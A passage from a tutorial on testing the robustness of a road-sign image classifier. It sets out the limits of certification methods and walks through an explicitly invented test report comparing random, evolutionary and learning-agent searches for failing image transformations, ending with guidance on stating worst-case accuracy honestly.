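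None of these methods has certified the road-sign classifier's whole search space. TSS has certified blur, shifts, brightness and contrast together, with 32.8% certified accuracy on ImageNet within narrow limits, and rotation with brightness, with 26.8%. It has not certified rotation, shifts, blur and JPEG compression in one chain. At ImageNet size, geometric certificates still depend on smoothing, whose guarantee is statistical. Every certificate also covers only the images tested, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* stresses, and does not extend to new images from the camera.

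### A test report for the road-sign classifier

Suppose the owner has hardened the road-sign classifier, and the tester has 1,000 signs that were not used to train the classifier or the agent. The search covers all six parameters within the limits set earlier. All the results here are invented.

| Measure | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered signs | 98.1% | 1,000 |
| Accuracy at one random setting per sign | 94.6% | 1,000 |
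| Correct at all 1,000 random settings | 74.2% | 1 million |
| Still correct after evolutionary search | 68.9% | 4.45 million more |
| Still correct after the learning agent's search | 69.7% | 4.45 million more, half for training |
| Correct under every setting tried by any method | 68.0% | 9.9 million in total |
| Certified for rotation alone, on 100 of the signs | 44% | Not applicable |
| Certified for all six parameters | Not available | Not applicable |

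The evolutionary search and the agent each ran with three random seeds and equal budgets on the 742 signs that random search had failed to break. Two people correctly read a failing picture of each of the 320 signs counted as failures.

The report should also give the results of the checks. The combined search found a planted weakness on 97 of 100 signs, while random draws with the same budget found it on 41. Doubling the budget on 200 of the signs where the search had found no failure found one more. On 100 other signs, a full sweep with ten values per parameter took another 100 million queries and found failures on 31. The combined search found failures on 29 of those 31.

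If the search missed failures at the same rate in the main test, about 22 more signs would fail and worst-case accuracy would be nearer 66%. This is a rough estimate based on two missed signs. A different sample of 1,000 signs could also move the result by about three points either way.

The certificate proves that 44 of the 100 signs are safe under rotation alone. The search found a failing angle for 12, and the other 44 are undecided. The certified 44% is not a lower limit for the main search's 68.0%, because the main search also changed position, brightness, blur and compression.

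The tester shouldn't write that the classifier "is 68% accurate in the worst case", since 68% is only the most it could be on these signs. An honest first sentence would be:

> For 32% of 1,000 test signs, we found a readable version within the stated limits that the classifier misreads. We found none for the other 68% in 9.9 million queries, but this does not prove that none exists.
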